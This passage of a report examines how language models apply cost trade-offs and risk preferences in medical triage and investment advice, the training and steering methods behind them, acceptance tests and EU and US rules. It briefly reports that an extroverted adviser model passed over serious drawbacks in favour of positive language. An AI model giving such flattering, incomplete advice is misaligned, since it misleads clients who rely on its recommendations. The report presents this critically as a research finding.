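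The models usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the target (80% to 120% of the way there) most often. With minimal reasoning, it was the most likely to stop short. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move the wrong way. Moves in the wrong direction were more common for the ratio of missed illnesses to false alarms than for the relative cost of deferral.

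The consistency scores of 74% to 77% under these instructions measure how closely each model's decisions match the trade-off estimated from those same decisions. A model could score 100% by reliably applying the wrong trade-off, so the scores don't show how often models followed the instructions.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether their estimates predict how much an instruction helps. They first calculated how much the total cost of errors would fall if a model kept its beliefs and fully adopted the specified costs. This prediction correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvement. Using the costs the model actually adopted raised the correlation to 0.91. They conclude that most of the shortfall comes from models adopting the costs imperfectly. That is plausible, but they needed the new decisions to estimate the adopted costs, so the higher figure is not a forecast.

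Giving models the true probability appeared to change how they weighed errors, as well as correcting their beliefs. Predictions of the benefit that held the models' error weights fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit, compared with 0.75 for predictions that let the weights change. A hospital that adds a better risk estimate to its prompt therefore can't assume that the model will keep weighing errors as it did before.

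### Training small models to apply supplied costs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested whether training can teach a model to use the costs it is given (*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, 2026). They trained six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, all small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. The training cases came from 20 datasets in domains including finance, medicine, education and equipment failure.

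The models could only act or hold, with no option to defer. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

In one case, a student has passed none of his first nine courses. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then drops out. The model should offer support if it thinks he has at least a 100/1,100 chance of dropping out, or about 9.1%.

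The researchers distinguished two kinds of error. A model may change its probability when the prompt mentions costs, even though the evidence is the same, or it may choose an action that contradicts the probability it has just stated. Before training, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their stated probabilities, compared with half for decisions made by coin toss.

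Each training example paired the probability the model gave before seeing any costs with the action that had the lowest expected cost under that probability. One version of the training taught the model to give short answers, and another taught it to write out the calculation. To test transfer, the researchers held out five domains and some ways of presenting the costs. The same decision could appear as an intervention, an insurance policy, a bet, a trade, a choice between a certain and an uncertain payment, or a ratio.

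Training on short answers reduced both kinds of error in every model, but they transferred differently:

| Error after training on short answers | New domains | New presentations |
|---|---|---|
| Action contradicts the stated probability | At most 3 percentage points more common than in familiar domains | 16% to 43% of decisions when the whole class of presentation was new |
| Mentioning costs shifts the probability | Two to three times as large as in familiar domains | At most 2 percentage points larger |

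Models that learned to write out the calculation made the most consistent decisions overall. With familiar presentations, the largest Gemma and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases. But when the whole class of presentation was new, three of the six models did worse than their untrained versions, which had also written out their reasoning. This suggests that those three had partly learned to recognise particular formats. An insurance policy and a bet require the same arithmetic, but in each the model has to work out which number is the cost of which mistake.

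### Recognising that a cost is missing

A model that always calculates an answer will do so even when the question omits the costs. Yamin and colleagues therefore replaced one or both costs in half of the questions with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model should then give a probability, identify which cost is missing and make no decision.

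Without training or written reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%, so the untrained models must have failed on some of the complete questions too, not just overlooked missing costs. After training on short answers, the smallest Gemma was right in 85% of cases and the other five in at least 93%.

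The same trained models still chose the wrong action in 12% to 27% of complete questions. Combining two models worked better. The first checks whether the question is complete and, if so, passes it to a second model trained only to decide. This arrangement was the most accurate for five of the six base models, with 88% to 99% of questions handled correctly from start to finish.

This is good evidence that small models can learn to detect a missing cost when the two costs to check for are known in advance. The experiment doesn't show that a model would detect other information missing from real requests, such as when an investor needs her money or whether a patient would accept surgery.

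### Penalising contradictions

Training need not specify any costs or correct answers. *Revealed Rationality*, by the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews, proposes penalising a model whenever its answers contradict each other. The simplest penalty applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. It should then be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains, and 25 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects 55 cents and pays out 50, whatever the weather. The penalty is this guaranteed profit, 5 cents per dollar of the tickets' combined face value. It is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are consistent.

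Andrews proposes similar penalties for choices. One uses the critical cost efficiency index from the budget tests described earlier. He proves that drawing prices at random avoids the cases in which contradictory choices still have an index of 1, under conditions such as the model always spending its whole budget. Another penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. The model buys claims that each pay out in one possible state of the world, and the penalty depends on whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can explain all its purchases. Andrews found no earlier use of such a test on language models.

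*Revealed Rationality* proposes these penalties but does not train a model with them, so it provides no evidence of transfer. It cites an experiment in which training models to copy the predictions of a model that reasons correctly about probabilities improved their performance on new tasks, but that experiment did not use the penalties. Andrews also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and penalising contradictions between the answers, which would directly address the effects of wording.

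As in the budget tests, a model could also avoid a penalty by following a mechanical rule. Andrews accepts that consistency doesn't determine whether a model's goals are good, and he intends the penalties to supplement other training.

### Training towards a chosen attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster gave one model a chosen level of risk aversion by training it on portfolio choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compared training with methods that need less compute, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Prompts that encouraged boldness or caution had large effects. On a questionnaire about financial risk, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 25.6 to 42.2 with a bold prompt and to 14.7 with a cautious one. However, such prompts make a model more or less willing to take risks without setting an exact level. Adding up to 40 examples of the desired choices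 to the prompt did not make models choose more like the target.

The targets were six utility functions. One is logarithmic, so each doubling of the payoff adds the same utility. Under this function, an even chance of $100 or $200 is worth about $141, less than the average payoff of $150. The researchers used each target to generate choices between lotteries, then trained the models on those choices in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the target's choice, while direct preference optimisation teaches it to favour that choice over the rejected one.

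| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Match with the target, across six targets | Best possible match |
|---|---|---|
| Two lotteries, supervised fine-tuning | 68% to 92% | 94% to 99.9% |
| Two lotteries, direct preference optimisation | 91% to 98% | 94% to 99.9% |
| Four lotteries, direct preference optimisation | 73% to 84% | 84% to 99.6% |

The best possible match is below 100% because the target choices were partly random. The training carried over fairly well from choices between two lotteries to choices among four, where guessing would match only 25% of the time.

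The training carried over less well to other domains. On the questionnaire about five kinds of risk, it mainly changed the answers about money and had little effect on those about health, ethics, recreation and social risks. A bank might welcome this, since a client who wants bolder investments may not want a bolder attitude to health. But training a model on cautious lottery choices probably won't make it cautious in general.

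### Changing the model's internal activity

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, changed a model's attitude to risk without retraining it. They had the model, Gemma 2 9B, make 3,000 choices between gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they kept the gamble the model had picked and replaced the other with a random new one. Gambles the model preferred remained in the choices longer, so how often a gamble appeared indicated how strongly the model preferred it. They then looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted these preferences, and added or subtracted that pattern while the model answered other questions.

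Adding the pattern made Gemma choose the risky option more often in four standard gambles, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The method also changed how risky the model rated 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. The effect seems to transfer more broadly than that of the lottery training, which is a drawback for an investor who only wants a bolder portfolio. With the pattern added, Gemma also described stealing a cable television connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts.

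The transfer is also less direct than it sounds. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Zhu and colleagues chose the layer with the largest effect separately for each test. This was layer 39 for gambles and layer 8 for ratings, so the results don't show that one setting works well for both. Choosing the layer by its performance on the test itself probably also makes the effects look stronger. In the later four-model experiment described above, patterns taken from a model's choices in one game had little effect in another.

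This kind of steering, like a bold or cautious prompt, has a direction and a strength, but the strength doesn't correspond to any particular cost or level of risk aversion. A user would still have to measure the model's choices after each adjustment and, in practice, would need an open-weight model.

### Consistent choices can still be wrong

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of being ill, and for her the harm of a missed illness is 5, of a false alarm 1 and of a deferral 0.5. Each of the four invented models in the table is perfectly consistent, because it chooses the decision with the lowest expected harm given its own beliefs and harm values.

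| Model's belief | Its costs (missed illness, false alarm, deferral) | Decision | Expected cost to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5, 1, 0.5 | Defers | 0.5 |
| 5% | 5, 1, 0.5 | Declares her healthy | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1, 1, 0.5 | Declares her healthy | 1.5 |
| 5% | 50, 1, 0.5 | Defers | 0.5 |

The model in the last row greatly underestimates her risk and greatly overestimates the cost of missing an illness. The two errors cancel, so it makes the right decision. If a hospital then told it to use her actual costs, it would classify her as healthy, and her expected cost would triple. So even when a model fully adopts the costs it is given, its decision can get worse if its estimate of the risk is wrong.

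Training for consistency doesn't correct such beliefs. Yamin and colleagues trained each model on its own probabilities and acknowledge that their measures assess coherence rather than accuracy. If a model assigns too low a probability to a failing student dropping out, this training makes it withhold support more consistently.

The rule they taught can also be wrong for someone who dislikes risk. Suppose a woman can pay $100 to insure against an 8% chance of losing $1,100. Her expected loss without insurance is $88, so a model that minimises expected cost in dollars will advise her not to buy it. But if losing $1,100 would mean missing her rent, she has good reason to pay $12 more than the expected loss. The rule gives her the right answer only if the costs supplied to the model reflect how bad each outcome would be for her, not just the dollar amounts.

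## What safeguards would a high-stakes deployment need?

A firm or hospital that uses a language model to recommend investments or treatments needs to know whose preferences the recommendation reflects, and whether the same person would have received different advice if the question had been asked differently. Each failure described so far suggests a safeguard. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards separately, mostly with simulated clients or small models, but there is little evidence about how they work together.

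| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model fills gaps in a request with its own default | Ask the client or patient what she wants | Tested on people playing investors, with mixed results |
| The model applies a trade-off it is given only roughly | State the trade-off in numbers and check the resulting choices | Tested on medical decisions, where models often missed the target |
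| Order, wording, extra options and domain change the answers | Test on the firm's own cases, with reordered, reworded and enlarged menus | Common in research, but nobody has measured the benefit to clients |
| Small disturbances reverse close choices | Repeat close cases and send them to a person | Proposed |
| Decisions contradict stated probabilities | Let the model estimate and a fixed rule decide | Tested in parts |
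| Attitudes differ between versions and prompts | Retest after every change | Proposed |
| Models describe their own trade-offs poorly | Record what went in and what came out | Built into one research system, with no measured benefit |

### Asking investors what they want

A client's own preferences should replace the model's default, but she may not know how to describe them. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could discover such preferences through conversation. It used data from 60 of the 64 people recruited at a university. Each participant read a description of an invented investor and answered the model's questions as that investor would. Each of the three investors had three preferences for the model to find. The conservative one, for example, wanted value stocks, regular dividends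 and companies that hold up in a recession. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

The table shows what share of preferences the model and a human financial expert each identified using the same instructions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Investor | Human expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, keen on healthcare | 78% | 78% |
| Conservative, seeking income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking, seeking undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |

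The expert's figures are rough because only three participants per investor spoke to the expert. Each percentage covers nine preferences, so a single miss lowers it by 11 points. Still, with the risk-taking investor, the model did little better than guessing.

Some errors came from participants confusing growth stocks with value stocks, or companies that follow the economy's ups and downs with companies that don't. The model also recorded preferences that participants had not expressed, mostly when they were unsure or gave contradictory answers. One contradiction was wanting shares in non-essential consumer goods, which do well in booms and badly in recessions, while also wanting shares that the economy doesn't affect. Takayanagi and colleagues suggest that an adviser should detect such contradictions, but they did not test this.

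The participants then discussed four stocks with the model, one conversation per stock, and ranked the stocks. An expert had already ranked them by how many of the investor's three preferences each one met. The next table gives the average rank correlation between the two rankings. Elicitation counts as successful if the model found at least two of the three preferences.

| Adviser | All participants | Elicitation succeeded | Elicitation failed |
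|---|---|---|---|
| No client profile | 0.11 | – | – |
| Client profile | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Client profile, extroverted manner | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Client profile, conscientious manner | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

An accurate profile helped, since 0.48 is significantly better than 0.11. The evidence is weaker for the researchers' other conclusion, that an inaccurate profile makes the adviser steer investors towards the wrong stocks. The averages imply that only seven or eight people make up the −0.23, and the average correlation for seven random rankings of four stocks would have a standard error of about 0.22. A participant who misunderstood the investor would also tend to get both the model's questions and the stock ranking wrong, whatever the adviser told her.

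Participants could not tell which adviser was better. They rated the advisers with and without a profile about equally on six of seven questions, including whether the adviser understood their needs. They were keener to use the extroverted adviser again than the conscientious one (5.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). The extroverted adviser's users ranked the stocks less well, though this may be chance, as the researchers do not report the difference as significant. But that adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, so a firm shouldn't treat satisfied clients as evidence of good advice.

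A client who can't tell a growth stock from a value stock can't correct a profile that uses those terms, even if the firm reads it back to her. The firm could instead describe consequences, such as losing $8,000 of her $50,000 in a bad year, and ask whether she could accept that loss. This proposal would need testing with people investing their own money. It would also need separate testing with patients, because the experiment didn't include medical choices.

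### Keeping preferences outside the language model

A conversation can also supply data to a separate statistical model of what the client wants. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, released in September 2026. A language model phrases the questions and interprets free-text answers, while the statistical model values each portfolio by a weighted sum of its scores on dimensions such as risk and income. The client's weights are unknown at the start, so the system holds 200 candidate sets and raises the probability of those that fit her answers.

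Suppose a client is either safety-minded or growth-minded, with equal probability. A safety-minded client would pick the safer of two portfolios 90% of the time, and a growth-minded client would pick it 20% of the time. If the client picks the safer one, the probability that she is safety-minded rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%.

GUIDE chooses questions by how much they should reduce its uncertainty about the client's ranking of the portfolios:

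expected gain = H − Σ P(o) · H(o)

H is the present uncertainty, measured as entropy, and H(o) is the uncertainty that would remain after answer o. If the two investors in the example have different rankings, H is 1 bit before the question and 0.60 bits on average afterwards, a gain of 0.40 bits. A question that both would answer the same way provides no gain. GUIDE adjusts this gain in several ways, for example by favouring types of question that have recently been informative.

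A weighted sum handles absolute limits badly, because a high enough return can outweigh any risk. GUIDE therefore also stores rules. A hard rule, such as a maximum level of risk, removes every portfolio that breaks it, while a soft rule only counts against them.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, played by another language model and given hidden weights. For each investor, they ran 50 simulations of 15 questions, with 75 portfolios to choose from. They measured regret, which is how far the recommended portfolio falls short of the best one, as judged by the investor's hidden weights.

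| Questions answered | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, choices between pairs only | GUIDE, all question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

GUIDE found good portfolios within five questions, but the full version's regret then doubled. The researchers think that later questions of less-used types disturbed an already good estimate. In deployment, GUIDE would stop once its estimate had settled. The experiment always ran to 15 questions, so it doesn't show that the stopping rule would act in time.

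The comparison's setup also favours GUIDE. The simulated investors valued portfolios by a weighted sum, as GUIDE assumes. GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Confusing growth with value was one of the main difficulties when people took part, but a simulated investor with fixed weights never does this. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

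Developers must also decide what the system should assume before a client has answered many questions. GUIDE can start from patterns in an American survey of investors, after a developer has reviewed them and edited or dropped any that seem unsuitable. One such pattern might lower the expected time horizon of everyone aged 55 or over, which would be wrong for a 60-year-old investing for her grandchildren until her answers outweighed it. The experiment gives little reason to take this risk. In versions that couldn't ask about new dimensions, regret after one question was 0.442 without the survey patterns and 0.444 with them. The large improvement came when the system could also discover new dimensions, but every version that could do this also used the survey patterns, so their contribution remains unclear.

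### Letting a fixed rule decide

In its last step, GUIDE uses arithmetic to recommend the portfolio with the highest expected utility among those that break no hard rule. It applies the given trade-off exactly, unlike the language models in the medical experiments.

A hospital could divide the work in the same way. The language model would estimate the probability of illness, and ordinary software would apply harm ratings agreed with the patient. Suppose the estimate is 8%, a false alarm is rated 1 and further testing 0.5. If a patient rates a missed illness at 5, declaring her healthy has an expected harm of 0.4, which is less than the harm of a test. If another patient rates it at 10, the expected harm is 0.8 and she should have the test. Their preferences change the decision but not the estimate. The hospital can also program the software to withhold a decision when a rating is missing,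 which is simpler than training a model to detect the gap.

The estimate matters more under this arrangement because nothing later corrects it. The hospital would have to check against outcomes that about 8% of the patients given an 8% chance of being ill are ill. If the true figure were 16%, the rule would send home patients who should have been tested. The model should also give its estimate before it sees any costs, since Yamin and colleagues found that mentioning costs can shift the estimate.

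Separating the probability estimate from the decision can also lose information. In the earlier diagnosis experiments, the models' decisions contained information about who was ill that their stated probabilities left out, and a rule that uses only the probability ignores it. Researchers have tested various combinations of estimates, decisions and supplied costs, but a hospital would still need to compare the complete system with its current practice.

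### An acceptance test for an investment adviser

Whatever the design, a firm needs to test the whole system on the kind of case it will handle, because a model that makes consistent triage decisions may still give inconsistent investment advice. The following test, which uses invented numbers, is for an adviser that recommends one of two funds.

The firm prepares 200 client cases, each with the client's goals, savings, time horizon and tolerable loss. It writes eight versions of each case that should all lead to the same recommendation. The versions combine two orders of the funds, two wordings, and a menu of either two funds or those two plus a third that is worse than both in every respect. The firm runs each version in a new conversation with the settings that clients will get. A human adviser first checks that the wordings are equivalent, since changing "savings" to "retirement savings"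 could reasonably change the advice.

A case counts as changed if the eight recommendations are not all the same. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Split of the eight answers | Cases | Answers outside the majority | Chance that two random presentations disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 176 | 0 | 0% |
| 7–1 | 10 | 10 | 25% |
| 6–2 | 6 | 12 | 43% |
| 5–3 | 5 | 15 | 54% |
| 4–4 | 3 | 12 | 57% |

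The recommendation changed in 24 of the 200 cases, or 12%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a wrong recommendation costs. The firm should work this out from the client's attitude to risk and not the model's. Suppose the wrong fund costs a client the equivalent of 2% of her savings a year, and the firm accepts an expected loss from inconsistency of at most $20 per client per year. If it cautiously treats every changed case as a wrong recommendation, then

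highest acceptable share of changed cases = $20 / loss from a wrong recommendation

A sample of 200 can also, by chance, have a smaller share of changed cases than the system's true share. The last column therefore gives the largest number of changed cases at which we can still be 95% confident that the true share is below the limit.

| Client's savings | Loss from a wrong recommendation | Highest acceptable share | Changed cases allowed out of 200 |
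|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $100 | 20% | 30 |
| $20,000 | $400 | 5% | 4 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | 2% | 0 |
| $500,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% | Cannot pass |

With 24 changed cases, the adviser passes only for clients with $5,000. For clients with $500,000, even no changes in 200 cases would not be enough, because the true share of changed cases could still be as high as 1.5%. The firm would need about 1,500 cases with no changes. The thresholds differ between clients because the firm set a fixed dollar limit. If it instead accepted a fixed percentage of each client's savings, the threshold would be the same for everyone.

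A model can recommend the wrong fund in all eight presentations, so passing the test would not show that its advice is good. The firm should add cases with a clear answer, such as a client who needs her money before a long-term investment pays out. The small Qwen model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied got about half of such cases wrong.

### What an average hides from the client

In the invented results, 1,551 of the 1,600 answers (97%) agree with the majority for their case, counting half the answers in a tie. Reporting only this average would make the adviser look better than the 12% does, because most answers come from cases where the answer never changes.

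Averages over clients can hide even more. Suppose the model advises 200 clients. Under one wording it recommends the bond fund to half of them and the share fund to the rest, and under another wording it swaps the two groups. The model recommends the bond fund to 50% of clients both times, even though every client's recommendation has changed.

Researchers average over presentations to separate a model's preferences from its bias towards a position. But a client sees one presentation and gets one answer. If the eight answers in her case split 4–4, the fund she receives depends on how the options were presented, which has nothing to do with her.

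Averaging can protect a client if the deployed system does it before answering. The firm could run all eight presentations for each client and recommend the fund that wins most of them. This requires eight times as many queries, and some votes will still be close or tied.

### Sending close cases to a person

In the illustration, the firm would refer 12% of clients to a human adviser if it referred every case without a unanimous answer. Running only two randomly chosen presentations would cost less but would catch only nine or ten of the 24 changed cases on average. If the firm knew that most changes came from the order of the funds, it could catch more by always comparing the two orders.

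The firm should refer decisions to a person based on disagreement it has measured, not on the model's stated uncertainty. A model's stated neutrality is weak evidence about its choices, and some models give neutral answers so often that a person would end up deciding nearly everything.

GUIDE has two mechanisms that could serve as triggers. It reports the gap in expected utility between its recommendation and the runner-up. Before recommending anything, it also asks the few extra questions most likely to overturn the result, and returns to ordinary questioning if the result changes. Tiwari and colleagues do not report how much either mechanism improves the recommendations.

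When human advisers are scarce, they should first review the cases with the largest expected loss, which may not be those with the narrowest splits. If the majority answer is right, a client with a 7–1 split and $10,000 at stake has an expected loss of $1,250 from seeing one of the eight presentations at random. A client with a 4–4 split and $100 at stake has an expected loss of $50.

Referring a case to a person works only if that person can judge it better than the model. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants failed to notice poor advice, but they were not professional advisers. Asking the human adviser to choose a fund before seeing the model's recommendation would keep the model from influencing her choice and show how often the two agree.

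### Retesting and keeping records

A test result applies only to the model and prompt tested. A new model version or a reworded prompt can change the model's attitude to risk, and adding a better risk estimate to the prompt may change how it weighs errors. So the firm should repeat the acceptance test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the information the prompt contains.

The firm should also compare the new recommendations with the old ones, case by case. An old version might recommend the bond fund to a client in all eight presentations, and a new version the share fund in all eight. Both versions are stable, but the client now gets the opposite advice. The firm also needs to hold some cases back from the developers. If they adjust the prompt until it passes the same 200 cases, the test result will overstate how well the system handles new clients.

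When a client complains, the firm has to be able to reconstruct what happened, so it needs a record of the exact prompt, the order of the options, the model version and settings, the client's profile, the recommendation and any referral or refusal. If the same model is still available, the firm can then present the same case in other ways to see whether the advice changes. Asking the model to explain its advice is a poor substitute, because models are bad at reporting the trade-offs they use.

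GUIDE logs every answer and can rebuild its estimate of the client's preferences from the log. It can also show how much each dimension contributed to a portfolio's lead over the runner-up. A developer could then see, for instance, that a recommendation depended mostly on an assumption about time horizon that the client never confirmed. The log and this breakdown are easier to inspect than a language model's internal activity, but they explain only the statistical model, not how the language model interpreted the client's words.

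### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The duties for uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The EU postponed both in its Digital Omnibus on AI, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Use | Duties apply from |
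|---|---|
| Assessing creditworthiness; assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates do not depend on when the standards appear, so companies should not count on a further delay, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Other parts of the Act already apply, such as the requirement, in force since 2 August 2026, to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system.

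A lender whose credit-scoring system is on the market before December 2027 can generally keep using it without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. This legal test is a poor guide to when to retest the system, because rewording a prompt can change what a model recommends but may not count as a significant design change.

The European Union says the AI Act's high-risk requirements respond to risks including "unpredictable model behaviour" and "poor robustness or accuracy". Credit decisions that change with the order of the information seem to fit that description, but the Act does not name a test of preference consistency. More specific advice may follow, since the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after release, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

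Investment advice is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the main duties of the adviser in the acceptance test come from investment law. Under the EU's MiFID II directive, a firm that gives investment advice must ask about the client's knowledge, experience, finances, ability to bear losses, aims and risk tolerance, and must recommend what suits her. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has similar rules. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest, given her investment profile. US investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty.

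These investment rules do not name a test of a model's preference consistency either. The detailed EU rules require firms to take steps to ensure that the information clients give is consistent, but this does not cover the model's recommendations. Technical standards or supervisors' guidance in finance or medicine may still require such a test. The suitability duties apply to the advice that a particular client receives, so a firm that knew only its model's average behaviour would struggle to show that it had met them for a client whose recommendation depended on which fund was presented first.
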